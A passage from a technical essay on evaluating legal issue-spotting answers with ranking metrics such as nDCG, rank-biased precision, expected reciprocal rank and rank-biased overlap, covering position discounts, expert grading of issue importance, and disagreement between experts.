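| Decisive issue second instead of first | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Last minor issue left out | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.94 |

Putting the decisive issue second lowers DCG by the same 0.74 points in both cases, but after division it reduces the score by 0.20 in the small case and 0.13 in the large one. This difference has some justification when the mistake is an omission, since leaving out one issue of two is a worse failure than leaving out one of seven. It is harder to justify for mistakes in order, because a partner who has to read past a minor issue to reach the decisive one loses the same time however many issues follow.

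At the extreme, a case has a single issue on its reference list. If its gain is g and it appears at position r, the answer's DCG is g / log₂(r + 1) and the ideal DCG is g. The gain cancels, leaving

nDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

Mitton and colleagues use this form for their tutoring conversations. The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third and 0.43 for fourth, so it falls more slowly than reciprocal rank. Of the two models compared in the previous section, the one that sometimes puts the decisive issue first has a mean nDCG of 0.67, and the one that always puts it second has 0.63. The first model is still ahead, but by less than on mean reciprocal rank.

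Because the gain cancels when a case has only one issue, the score depends on neither the issue's grade nor the choice between plain and exponential gains. A client whose only issue is a trivial late fee counts as much as one whose only issue could close the business. In a benchmark that mixes single-issue cases with larger ones, the experts' grades therefore affect the score in only some cases.

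### When averages disagree

Within one case, DCG and nDCG always put answers in the same order, because nDCG divides every answer's DCG by the same positive number. Jeunen and colleagues prove that the two orders can differ when scores are averaged over several cases, where the divisor varies. For example, suppose model A answers the small case above perfectly and puts the decisive issue third in the large one, while model B puts the decisive issue second in the small case and answers the large one perfectly.

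| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Position of decisive issue, small case | 1 | 2 |
| Position of decisive issue, large case | 3 | 1 |
| Mean DCG | 4.13 | 4.27 |
| Mean nDCG | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Total DCG / total ideal DCG | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Model B makes the smaller mistake and has the higher mean DCG and the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.75 against 0.67). Model A has the higher mean nDCG, however, because B's mistake is in the case with the smaller divisor.

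Jeunen and colleagues checked how often such reversals happen in practice. They trained 192 recommendation models on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings, and scored them with both metrics at a cut-off of 100. For about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs of models, mean nDCG reversed the order given by mean DCG. They note that the reversals would vanish if every user had the same number of relevant films. Legal reference lists are much shorter, so the 25% figure may not carry over, but they do vary in length and in their grades.

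They also compared the metrics with live results from a short-video platform with over 40 million users. For explicit signals such as likes in the main feed, a version of DCG that they had fitted to users' scrolling had a correlation of 0.98 with the daily results, while the matching nDCG had a correlation of −0.91. They caution against reading too much into this contrast, because longer sessions collect more likes but also leave more room to fall short of the ideal, which pushes DCG up and nDCG down. On 20 improvements that the live experiment had confirmed, both metrics moved in the right direction every time, though DCG usually detected the improvement with more confidence.

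They favor DCG because the platform's goal is the total reward over all sessions. A legal benchmark may have a different goal. If every client should count equally, whether the problem raises two issues or seven, averaging nDCG is appropriate, because averaging DCG would let complicated cases dominate the result. The dispute over averaging reciprocal ranks also applies to nDCG, because its possible values are unevenly spaced and differ from case to case.

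For evaluators who want totals but also a maximum score of 1, Jeunen and colleagues suggest normalizing after averaging, as in the last row of the table. Dividing the total DCG by the total ideal DCG always ranks models in the same order as mean DCG. Järvelin and Kekäläinen calculated their normalized curves in much the same way, dividing the average DCG at each position by the average ideal DCG. A benchmark can easily publish scores normalized before and after averaging, since both need the same data. If the two scores rank the models differently, separate scores for cases with few issues and cases with many will show where the difference comes from.

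## Position discounts and the reader they assume

A position discount such as DCG's logarithm models a reader who starts at the top of the list, reads one item at a time and may stop before the end. If 43% of readers reach the fourth item, an issue in fourth place helps only those 43%, so it keeps 43% of its gain.

Carterette shows that DCG can be read as the average benefit over all readers, where each reader stops at some item and benefits from everything up to that point. In this model, everyone sees the first item and 63% see the second, so 37% stop after the first. About 39% would go past the fourth item, and DCG@4 is calculated on the pessimistic assumption that they find nothing useful there.

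### Logarithmic, reciprocal and geometric discounts

Let d(r) be the discount factor, the share of its gain that an item at position r keeps. The three common curves are

logarithmic: d(r) = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

reciprocal: d(r) = 1 / r

geometric: d(r) = p^(r − 1)

The reciprocal discount uses the same numbers as reciprocal rank but applies them to every issue in the answer instead of only the first correct one.

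The geometric discount belongs to rank-biased precision (RBP), which Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, derived from a simple model of a reader. After each item, the reader goes on to the next with probability p, the reader's persistence, and otherwise stops. The probability stays the same however far the reader has got and whatever the items contain. With gains scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the metric is

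RBP = (1 − p) × (g₁ + p·g₂ + p²·g₃ + …)

Such a reader sees 1 / (1 − p) items on average, which is five when p is 0.8 and two when p is 0.5. Multiplying the total by 1 − p therefore gives an average gain per item read.

RBP does not adjust for the number of issues on the reference list, so a flawless answer can score well below 1. If the grades in the machine case are divided by 3, the ideal order gets an RBP of 0.38 with p = 0.8 and 0.73 with p = 0.5. Sakai lists this varying maximum as one of the metric's shortcomings. An evaluator can divide by the ideal score, as nDCG does, but then the metric depends on the full reference list again.

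The table shows how much of its gain the liability cap keeps at different positions.

| Position | Logarithmic | Reciprocal | Geometric, p = 0.8 | Geometric, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.125 | 0.21 | 0.008 |

The geometric curve with p = 0.8 discounts less than the logarithmic one through fifth place and more from sixth place on. On a list of 100 web pages, it therefore discounts more at almost every position, but on a typical list of three or four legal issues it discounts the least of any curve in the table.

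The curves also differ in how a reader's patience changes. Under the logarithmic discount, 37% of readers stop after the first item, but only 21% of those who reach the second item stop there, and 14% of those who reach the third. Under the reciprocal discount the figures are 50%, 33% and 25%. Carterette gives an explanation for this second pattern. If a population contains geometric readers of every persistence from 0 to 1 in equal numbers, the average of their discounts at position r is

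∫₀¹ p^(r − 1) dp = 1 / r

No individual becomes more patient, but the impatient readers leave first, so those who remain are more likely to continue.

Dividing by the ideal score under each curve gives the following results for the machine case. The padded answer again gets 1 throughout.

| Discount | Focused | Buried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Geometric, p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logarithmic | 0.82 | 0.76 |
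| Reciprocal | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Geometric, p = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

With p = 0.8, the buried answer scores 0.003 higher. A patient reader loses little by waiting for the cap and gains two more issues, but an impatient reader may stop before reaching the cap.

### What it costs to swap two issues

Swapping two neighbouring issues affects only the readers who stop between them. The loss is therefore the difference in the issues' gains multiplied by the share of readers who stop after the upper position.

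| Positions swapped | Logarithmic | Reciprocal | Geometric, p = 0.8 | Geometric, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Putting the breach above the cap in first and second place lowers DCG by 0.37, since their grades differ by one. The same mistake in fourth and fifth place would lower it by 0.04.

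Diaz and Ferraro (2022), in *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics*, object to this concentration at the top. They argue that changes in the first few positions dominate the difference between two rankings under both RBP and nDCG, so readers who want many relevant items count for much less than readers who want only a few. They propose comparing rankings in a way that gives the two groups more equal influence. Legal lists are short enough to limit the problem, but it remains for a lawyer checking that nothing has been missed, because the last item may matter to that lawyer as much as the first.

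### Readers who stop when they are satisfied

All the discounts so far depend only on position. A search user who finds an excellent page at the top, however, is less likely to need the second. Chapelle and colleagues (2009), in *Expected reciprocal rank for graded relevance*, criticised DCG for ignoring this and proposed a metric based on a "cascade" model, in which the reader goes down the list until an item satisfies them. If sᵣ is the probability that the item at position r satisfies someone who reads it, expected reciprocal rank (ERR) is

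ERR = s₁ / 1 + (1 − s₁) · s₂ / 2 + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) · s₃ / 3 + …

Each term is the probability that the reader stops at that position, multiplied by the reciprocal of the position. A common choice for the probability is (2^grade − 1) / 2^(highest grade). In the machine case, this gives 7/8 for the cap, 3/8 for the breach and 1/8 for each minor issue.

The focused and padded answers both get an ERR of 0.90, and the buried answer gets 0.38. An answer that named only the cap would get 0.88, so the other three issues together add less than 0.03 when the cap comes first. In Sakai's example of this effect, the probability that a reader stops at a highly relevant second item is 0.875 if the first item was useless, but only 0.109 if the first was highly relevant too.

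Chapelle and colleagues found that ERR agreed better with clicks on a commercial search engine than other metrics based on relevance grades did. Web pages on the same subject can replace one another, but a breach gives the client more reason to ask about the cap. ERR treats the breach as a partial substitute for the cap, so a complete answer that puts the breach first and the cap second scores only 0.65, compared with 0.93 on nDCG.

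The cascade makes more sense when the first issue ends the inquiry. If the client learns that the deadline for suing has passed and nothing can extend it, the remaining issues may not matter in practice. An evaluator who uses ERR for such cases should base the stopping probabilities on how often a lawyer would stop at that issue, because the standard formula derives them from importance alone.

### What web search can and cannot settle

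Zhang, Park and Moffat (2009), in *Click-based evidence for decaying weight distributions in search effectiveness metrics*, give some evidence about which curve describes people searching the web. They used clicks in a Microsoft search log to estimate how far down the results people looked. Among discounts that don't depend on the items' relevance, the geometric one fitted best, and they regard p = 0.8 as realistic for web search.

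They also cite eye-tracking research in which people looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Of the curves above, only the gentle geometric one comes close to that pattern of looking. Someone reading four issues in four short lines may see them all at a glance. If each issue takes a page, the reader has to get through three pages to reach the fourth, which is a reason to consider discounting by length of text instead of by item.

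Agreement with people's preferences doesn't clearly favor one discount either. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) tested metrics against users' choices between pairs of result lists. It found that different discounts suited different metrics, and that it was rare for one discount to do significantly better than all the others.

The logarithmic discount has a theoretical defense, although it came a decade after the metric. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) studied whether a metric's comparison of two ranking methods remains stable as the number of items grows. They first showed that, with a logarithmic discount, nDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method, even a bad one. The discount falls so slowly that the many late positions, whose weights are nearly equal, dominate the sum.

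But they also proved that, under mild conditions, standard nDCG will almost certainly give the higher score to the same one of two substantially different methods on all sufficiently large sets of items. They call this property consistent distinguishability. Discounts that fall somewhat faster than the logarithmic discount but more slowly than 1/r can also have it. They showed that discounts that fall substantially faster than 1/r lack the property, but could not settle the case of 1/r itself.

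A steep discount puts most of the weight on a few positions, however long the list is. If each position counts half as much as the one before, first place has half the total weight, and an item that lands there by luck can outweigh thousands of others. Wang and colleagues tried this discount on 40 popular web queries with 5,000 documents each, and a function that scored documents at random did about as well as two trained ranking models. A cut-off that stays fixed while the list grows has a similar weakness.

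These theorems have little bearing on an answer with four issues. A legal benchmark gets stable results by averaging over many cases, so it can use a geometric discount if that describes its readers, though it may need more cases. Sakai reports that RBP and ERR have less discriminative power than nDCG, meaning they find statistically significant differences between fewer pairs of systems. If a score depends mostly on the first issue or two, each case provides less information about the rest of the answer.

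### Partners, clients and examiners

A supervising partner with a call in two minutes is fairly close to Moffat and Zobel's reader. An interruption can come after any issue, and its timing doesn't depend on what the answer says. The evaluator can set p from the average number of issues a partner gets through. An average of two gives p = 0.5, and an average of four gives 0.75. A partner who has to sign the advice has a professional duty to read to the end, so a discount can then represent only the harm from delay, such as time spent on the late-notice issue before discovering that the cap makes the claim uneconomic.

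Clients vary more in how far they read. Some want to know only whether to sue and stop once they have an answer, as in the cascade model. Others read everything because they are paying for it. The reciprocal discount is a reasonable default for a mixed group, given Carterette's derivation, but that derivation assumes that every level of persistence is equally common. A firm that can ask its clients how far they read doesn't need to rely on this assumption.

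An examiner must read the whole answer, so the probability of reaching each issue is 1 and the discount disappears. The score is then the sum of the gains, as in a coverage rubric. But if the exam asks the candidate to advise a busy partner, the examiner is judging the answer on the partner's behalf, so the discount should be based on how likely the partner is to reach each issue.

### When the reader is a language model

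Increasingly the list goes to software, where one agent may spot the issues and another may research them or draft the advice. The closest evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine fetches passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, argue that a discount based on human readers is wrong for a language model, because the model processes all the passages together and doesn't stop partway down.

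In one experiment, the model Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions using a single relevant passage placed at different positions among irrelevant ones. It answered more accurately when the passage was near the beginning or the end than when it was in the middle. nDCG and reciprocal rank fell steadily as the passage moved down the list, so both were lowest when it came last, even though the model used it well there.

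They then tested more ordinary mixtures of five passages, with six open models and five sets of questions. For each question, they ranked ten mixtures by a metric and by the quality of the model's answers, then compared the two rankings. Precision, which ignores order, agreed with answer quality better than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and question set. Their own metric accounts for how useful or distracting each passage is to the model, and adding position weights learned from data hardly changed its agreement with answer quality. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set, the correlation was 0.615 with the weights and 0.611 without.

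Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, explain why the effect of position shrinks outside controlled tests. Real search engines rank misleading passages near the top along with relevant ones, so a position where the model makes less use of the text reduces the influence of both. Ordering passages to match the model's positional bias worked no better than shuffling them. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) accordingly proposes a main metric with no position discount, and a separate measure of harm for systems in which order or distraction matters.

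These studies used fairly small models and questions with short factual answers, so they don't show how a current model would treat a list of legal issues. But they remove the default argument for a human discount. If an agent reads the whole list before drafting, an evaluator should start with no discount and add one only if moving the cap changes the draft.

Order matters again when an agent works through the issues one at a time on a limited budget. Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, describe automated searches in which each document that the model judges uses up one unit of effort. Their framework allows logarithmic and geometric weights, but for finding as many relevant documents as possible they use a flat one:

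d(r) = 1 if r ≤ J, and 0 otherwise

where J is the number of documents the budget allows. A legal research agent that can afford to investigate two issues would have J = 2. Given the buried answer, it would spend its whole budget on misrepresentation and late notice, and collect 2 of the 5 points available. With a budget of four, it would collect all 7 points in any order.

### Asking experts what a delay should cost

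When no record of readers' behavior exists, an evaluator can ask experts to estimate the discount. In the simplest version, the evaluator describes a reader and a situation, then shows two answers that differ only in the position of one issue. For example, the evaluator might ask how many marks an answer should earn for naming the cap fourth if naming it first earns ten and the partner has two minutes. Asking about a single issue keeps the discount separate from the gain, which is the same in both answers.

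If the experts say five marks, the issue keeps half its gain after three steps, and a geometric discount needs p = 0.5^(1/3), or about 0.79. One question is not enough to determine the shape of the curve. A reply of 4.3 marks fits both the logarithmic discount and a geometric one with p = 0.755. The two differ in second place, where the logarithmic discount leaves 6.3 marks and the geometric one about 7.5, so the evaluator should ask about that position too. Since legal lists are short, the evaluator could also ask about every position and use the replies as the discount, without fitting a formula.

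Lawyers may find it easier to choose between whole answers than to assign marks. With the plain gains in the machine case and a geometric discount, anyone who prefers the focused answer to the buried one must have a persistence p below about 0.80. Anyone who prefers the buried answer to one naming only the cap must have a p above about 0.60. Two choices can therefore narrow p to a fairly small range, but that range depends on the gains. With exponential gains, the upper limit rises from 0.80 to 0.91, because a more valuable cap can also explain why someone prefers the focused answer.

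To deal with this, Zhou and colleagues first estimate a separate weight for each grade at each position, then split the weights into gains and discounts. If the split fits badly, moving an issue to a later position doesn't reduce the value of all grades by the same proportion. For instance, lawyers might think that a decisive issue loses most of its value in fourth place while a minor one loses almost none. No single discount curve would then reproduce their choices. In simulations, the method recovered the discounts for the top positions most accurately, because those positions affect more of the choices.

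Experts who picture different readers will give different replies. If one describes a partner with a persistence of 0.5 and another a partner with 0.8, the evaluator should average the discounts, not the persistences. Averaging the discounts leaves an issue in fourth place with 0.32 of its gain, while averaging the persistences to 0.65 leaves it with 0.27. If the disagreement is wide enough to change which model scores highest, a separate score for each kind of reader is more useful than the average.

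## Deciding which issues count and which is decisive

The focused answer scores higher than the buried one because an expert gave the liability cap 3 points and late notice only 1. Another expert might have swapped those grades, or left misrepresentation off the reference list. Someone has to choose the issues and grade them before any formula applies, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about both.

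### Which issues belong on the list

In *LePREC*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied which issues belong to a case, using 769 Malaysian court decisions on contract law. GPT-4o extracted the facts and issues from each judgment, then proposed further issues from the facts. With the help of three experienced legal scholars, the researchers decided to count an issue as relevant only if it directly addresses the main dispute or the core facts, which excludes general principles and background questions.

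Three annotators with legal training applied the rule independently. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.659, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar measure for pairs of annotators ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. They disagreed about a fair number of issues even though they had a written rule and a yes-or-no choice.

Language models did poorly at picking out the relevant issues from the generated candidates. Wang and colleagues put the precision of leading models at 62.26%. A model that accepted every candidate would have had the same precision, because the annotators accepted 607 of the 975. The two commercial models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones. The researchers got better results by having a model answer about 2,500 yes-or-no questions about each issue and weighting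 the answers with a simple linear formula. This raised F1 to about 80%, from 58% when GPT-4o judged relevance directly.

The annotators labeled which issues were relevant but not their order. Their labels are enough to compute precision, recall and the broad version of reciprocal rank, which accepts any listed issue, but not to check whether an answer puts the decisive issue first.

### Where importance grades come from

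If one expert ranks and grades the issues alone, the grades reflect a single coherent view of the case but also that person's quirks. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 reached 0.96. The professors graded whole essays rather than the importance of issues, but averaging should help with both because individual quirks partly cancel out.

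An evaluator with several experts can ask each one whether a good answer must mention the issue, and set the issue's gain to the share who say yes. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement*, get a similar gain without asking every expert about every item. They estimate the probability that a random user would find an item relevant, given the grade that one assessor gave it. This requires a sample of items that two assessors have graded independently.

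Suppose second experts call 80% of the issues that the first expert labeled major "major", and 20% of those the first labeled minor. The gains would then be 0.8 for a major label and 0.2 for a minor one. The more the experts disagree, the closer the gains are, which stops an evaluator from drawing a sharper distinction than the experts can reproduce.

Votes on whether an issue belongs in the answer may not identify the decisive one. If every expert wants both the cap and the breach included, the two tie. The evaluator then has to ask a separate question, such as which issue the client should hear about first.

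Labels with two levels have the same problem. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe an evaluation of answers of up to 400 words to search queries. The evaluators score each answer against a list of nuggets, small units of information that they look for in a text. A "vital" nugget must appear in a good answer, while an "okay" nugget is worth having but not essential. The weighted score is

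W = (v + 0.5 × o) / (V + 0.5 × O)

where V and O are the numbers of vital and okay nuggets on the list, and v and o are the credits the answer earns for each kind. A nugget that the answer only partly expresses earns half a credit in the lenient version and nothing in the strict one.

The weight of one half is a convention, but it can change which system ranks first. On the first 21 queries that human assessors finished checking, one system led on vital nuggets alone with 0.667 and on the strict weighted score with 0.595. On the lenient weighted score, a system that had come third on vital nuggets overtook it, 0.614 to 0.611.

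The labels also depend on who assigns them. For a query about African rulers' part in the triangular slave trade, GPT-4o labeled the rulers' alliances with European traders as "okay" and their wars to capture slaves as "vital". A human assessor, who saw the suggested nuggets without labels, gave each the opposite label.

The next table shows how the source of the grades affects nDCG in the machine case. The votes are invented. All five experts vote for the cap and the breach, two vote for late notice and one votes for misrepresentation.

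| Source of the gains | Cap | Breach | Misrepresentation | Late notice | Focused | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert's grades | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Share of votes | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Vital and okay labels | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Only the issue that decided the case in court | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

Vital and okay labels put the buried answer ahead, because they narrow the gap between the cap and the other issues.

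Many benchmarks already have rubric weights that could be used to rank issues, but these weights can reflect effort and presentation as well as importance. In German law exams, according to Nagl, graders attach points to the steps of the expected solution, and one proposal reserves 15 to 25% of the total for structure, style and language. Under such a scheme, a difficult side issue could earn more points than a simple decisive one. An evaluator who uses the weights should check with the rubric's author that the issue with the most points is also the most urgent for the client.

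An issue can also be important because omitting it would cause harm. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026), an untested design for medical answers, gives the lowest completeness mark only to answers that omit several critical components, such as a diagnosis that a doctor must not miss. A filing deadline is a legal equivalent. The parties may never argue about it, but a lawyer who overlooks it can lose the whole claim.

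### Testing whether importance weights help

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested whether factual accuracy scores reflect an error in the most important part of an answer. They had GPT-4o write a paragraph in reply to each of 6,733 queries from six datasets, then make two altered versions of each paragraph, one without the key information and one with that information wrong. For example, in the answer to a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the wrong version changed Apache to Sioux and left the rest alone.

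A common way to score such a paragraph is to split it into small claims and calculate the share that a trusted source supports. The researchers compared this with a version that counts only the claims a model labeled vital to the query. They made the same comparison for recall, using lists of nuggets.

| Queries with a single answer | Normal | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
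| Precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

A wrong key fact lowered ordinary precision by 6 percentage points and precision on vital claims by 24. Leaving out the key fact barely changed either kind of precision but halved recall on vital nuggets.

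The advantage was much smaller for open-ended requests such as a short biography, where a wrong key fact lowered precision on vital claims by 7 points and ordinary precision by 5. Wanner and colleagues explain that such requests have no clear hierarchy of information, so the model labels far more of it vital. A legal problem with five issues of similar weight is closer to these requests, while one with a single decisive issue is closer to the queries where the advantage was larger.

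They leave open where numerical weights should come from. One option is to rank all the claims and give each a little less weight than the one above it. They call this a strong assumption, because it requires every claim to be strictly more important than the next.

### Hindsight

A court's judgment seems to avoid these difficulties only in part. It records which issues the judges had to resolve and which one settled the case, but it comes at the end of a dispute, and an adviser has to spot the issues near the beginning.

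A Malaysian insurance case in the LePREC data shows the difference. An insurer refused to pay for a warehouse fire, alleging arson. The courts disagreed about the cause of the fire, and the insurer eventually asked the Federal Court to review its own decision, which had favored the owner. The annotators had answer sheets that included the court's own issues, and they marked as irrelevant the question of whether the policy covered the damage. This made sense at the review stage, because the Federal Court doesn't interpret policies afresh and coverage matters only once the cause is known. But a lawyer advising the owner the day after the fire would have read the policy first.

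Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judges have already refined the facts and issues in published judgments, and they suggest testing on the parties' own submissions. Those submissions would be closer to what an adviser sees, although they too are written after someone has decided what to argue.

Outcomes also depend partly on luck. Suppose an argument succeeds in one case out of five. When it succeeds, the judgment records it as the decisive issue, but a lawyer who put it first for all five clients would have misdirected four of them. A benchmark built on winning issues would reward that lawyer's answer in the successful case and penalize a more sensible one.

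To avoid this, experts can grade the issues using only what the adviser knew at the time, without seeing the judgment. They can then check their list against the court's decision. If the issue that settled the case is missing, they should reconsider the list. If it is there with a low grade, that grade may still be right.

### Issues that fall away

The answer to an earlier issue can also make a later one unimportant. In the machine case, a lawyer might reasonably conclude that the buyer reported the defect too late and has no claim. The breach and the cap then no longer affect the result, but an answer that names only late notice still gets 0.19 against the full reference list. It gets 1 if the evaluator instead uses a separate list for this line of reasoning, containing only late notice.

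Nagl describes the same dilemma with exam points. Suppose one question is worth four points, and a later question worth six arises only if the answer to the first is yes. A student who defensibly answers no can earn at most four points out of ten. Marking that student out of four is no better, because a shorter piece of work can then earn full marks. The examiner has to set a rule for comparing the two paths.

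German examination law also forbids examiners to count one error twice, which a score based on omissions could easily do. If the lawyer is wrong about late notice and therefore omits the breach and the cap, the lawyer loses marks twice for one mistake.

Issue spotting allows a simpler solution than a full exam answer because the task is to name the questions, not settle them. The lawyer may be wrong about late notice, so the client still needs to know about the cap. German exams sometimes ask for an auxiliary opinion, in which the student discusses the issues that would arise if the first conclusion were wrong. A benchmark can similarly tell models to list every issue that matters on any reasonable view of the earlier ones.

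### Two experts and several defensible orders

Suppose expert A gives the original grades, with the cap as the decisive issue. Expert B thinks late notice could defeat the whole claim. B therefore gives late notice 3 points, the breach 2, and the cap and misrepresentation 1 each. The table shows the nDCG of each answer under both sets of grades and under three ways of combining them. The padded answer lists misrepresentation third and late notice fourth.

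| Answer | Expert A | Expert B | Mean of the scores | Higher score | Averaged grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Buried | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Under expert B's grades, the focused answer loses almost half its score because it omits late notice, and the buried answer moves from last under A's grades to first. Even if B had only swapped the grades of the cap and the breach, the buried answer would still beat the focused one by 0.77 to 0.75.

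Averaging the experts' grades before scoring is a poor compromise. The buried answer gets 0.88, more than it would get under either expert's grades. The cap, the breach and late notice each get 2 points, so the list no longer has a decisive issue, although both experts think the case has one. The ideal DCG falls from 5.19 to 4.69, which raises every answer's score.

The choice between the mean and the higher score depends on why the experts disagree. If only one of them can be right and nobody knows which, the mean reflects that uncertainty. With the mean, no answer can score above 0.90, and an answer that opens with the breach, which neither expert considers decisive, can tie for the best score.

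If both orders are good ways to advise the client, the higher score is fairer, because an answer that fully follows either one gets 1. Some lawyers, for example, would put the breach before the cap because a seller who isn't liable has no need of a cap. But each extra accepted order can only raise scores, so the experts should choose the accepted orders before they see any answers.

Tied grades are a compact way to accept several orders. If the cap and late notice each get 3 points, an answer can open with either without losing marks. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of a tie. Two items may share a place, or one may belong ahead of the other but nobody knows which. Only the first meaning justifies full marks for either order. For the second, the evaluator can score the answer against each possible order and average the scores.

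It is less clear whether such disagreements change the ranking of whole systems. Demeester and colleagues cite early studies with yes-or-no judgments in which disagreement between assessors had only minor effects on comparisons of search engines, but also a 2008 study in which differences in assessors' tasks and expertise did affect those comparisons. A legal benchmark that uses both litigators and contract lawyers should therefore report results for each group separately.

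### Comparing whole orders

Experts may be able to rank issues without being able to say that one is worth three times as much as another. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, favor asking people which of two items is better, because people answer faster and more consistently this way than when they grade items one at a time. Comparisons also reveal differences between items with the same grade. In the data used in the paper, 55 passages had the top grade as answers to a question about foods rich in iron, although some were much more complete than others. A list of four issues has only six pairs and a list of seven has 21, so a legal expert could compare every pair.

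Items with equal grades can come in any order, so expert A's grades allow two ideal orders, which differ only in whether misrepresentation or late notice comes third. An evaluator can then score an answer by its similarity to the closest ideal order, a measure that Clarke and colleagues call compatibility.

The evaluator still has to choose a measure of similarity. Kendall's tau compares two lists pair by pair:

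τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Experts A and B agree on one pair, since both put the breach above misrepresentation. They disagree on three pairs, and at least one expert ties the issues in each of the other two, so τ is (1 − 3) / 6 = −0.33. Corsi and Urbano explain that this version, tau-a, suits a comparison with a reference order. For agreement between two lists of equal standing, tau-b corrects for ties and gives −0.40 here.

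Tau works well when both lists contain the same items. Pradeep and colleagues used it to compare two rankings of 45 sets of system answers, one from a fully automatic evaluation and the other from a mostly human one. Tau was 0.78 for the overall rankings but averaged 0.52 within individual queries. Automatic labeling and matching are therefore safer for comparing models over many cases than for judging answers to a single case.

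*Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes, in a different setting, two drawbacks of tau that also apply to comparing an answer with a reference list. Tau needs the same items in both lists, and it gives every rank equal importance. If an evaluator applies it only to the issues that both lists contain, the focused answer gets a perfect 1 for naming the cap before the breach, and so would an answer that named only the breach and misrepresentation. Swapping the top two issues in a list of four also lowers tau as much as swapping the bottom two.

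Rank-biased overlap (RBO) deals with both problems. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists that may be incomplete or share only some members. The evaluator compares the first item of each list, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If A_d is the share of the first d items that the lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p·A₂ + p²·A₃ + …)

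A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list, as in rank-biased precision.

The score needs adjusting for short lists, because two identical lists of four issues get only 0.81 with p = 0.8. The number of shared items stops at four while d keeps growing. Dividing by the score of a perfect answer, as nDCG does, gives the following results against the closer of expert A's two ideal orders.

| Answer | Kendall's tau, shared issues only | RBO, p = 0.8 | RBO, p = 0.5 | nDCG |
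|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Buried | −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Padded | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

RBO penalizes the buried answer much more than nDCG does, because neither of that answer's first two issues is among the first two on the ideal list. But RBO uses only the order, so swapping the cap and the breach lowers the score by the same amount whether the cap is slightly more important or ten times as important. nDCG is the better choice if the experts can defend their grades. If they can defend only an order, RBO is better for scoring answers, which may omit or add issues, and tau is better for comparing experts who have ranked the same list.

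The formula may matter less than how experts make their judgments. When Clarke and colleagues used RBO to calculate compatibility from ordinary grades, the resulting ranking of 42 search systems was almost identical to nDCG's, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.96. After they added side-by-side comparisons of the best passages, compatibility showed significant differences between strong systems that nDCG would not have shown.

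## Finding and matching the issues in an answer

The calculations so far used lists of named issues, such as "liability cap" and "late notice". A real answer is written in sentences, so a grader has to identify the issues and their order before applying any formula. For example, if an answer begins, "Clause 14 restricts what you can recover, so check it before you pay for experts," the grader has to recognize the liability cap as the first issue.

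The grader splits the answer into issues, matches each one to the reference list, merges items that raise the same issue, and records the order in which the issues first appear. Benchmarks often use a judge model for the splitting and matching. A mistake in either step can change a rank score a lot, even when it barely changes F1.

### Splitting the answer

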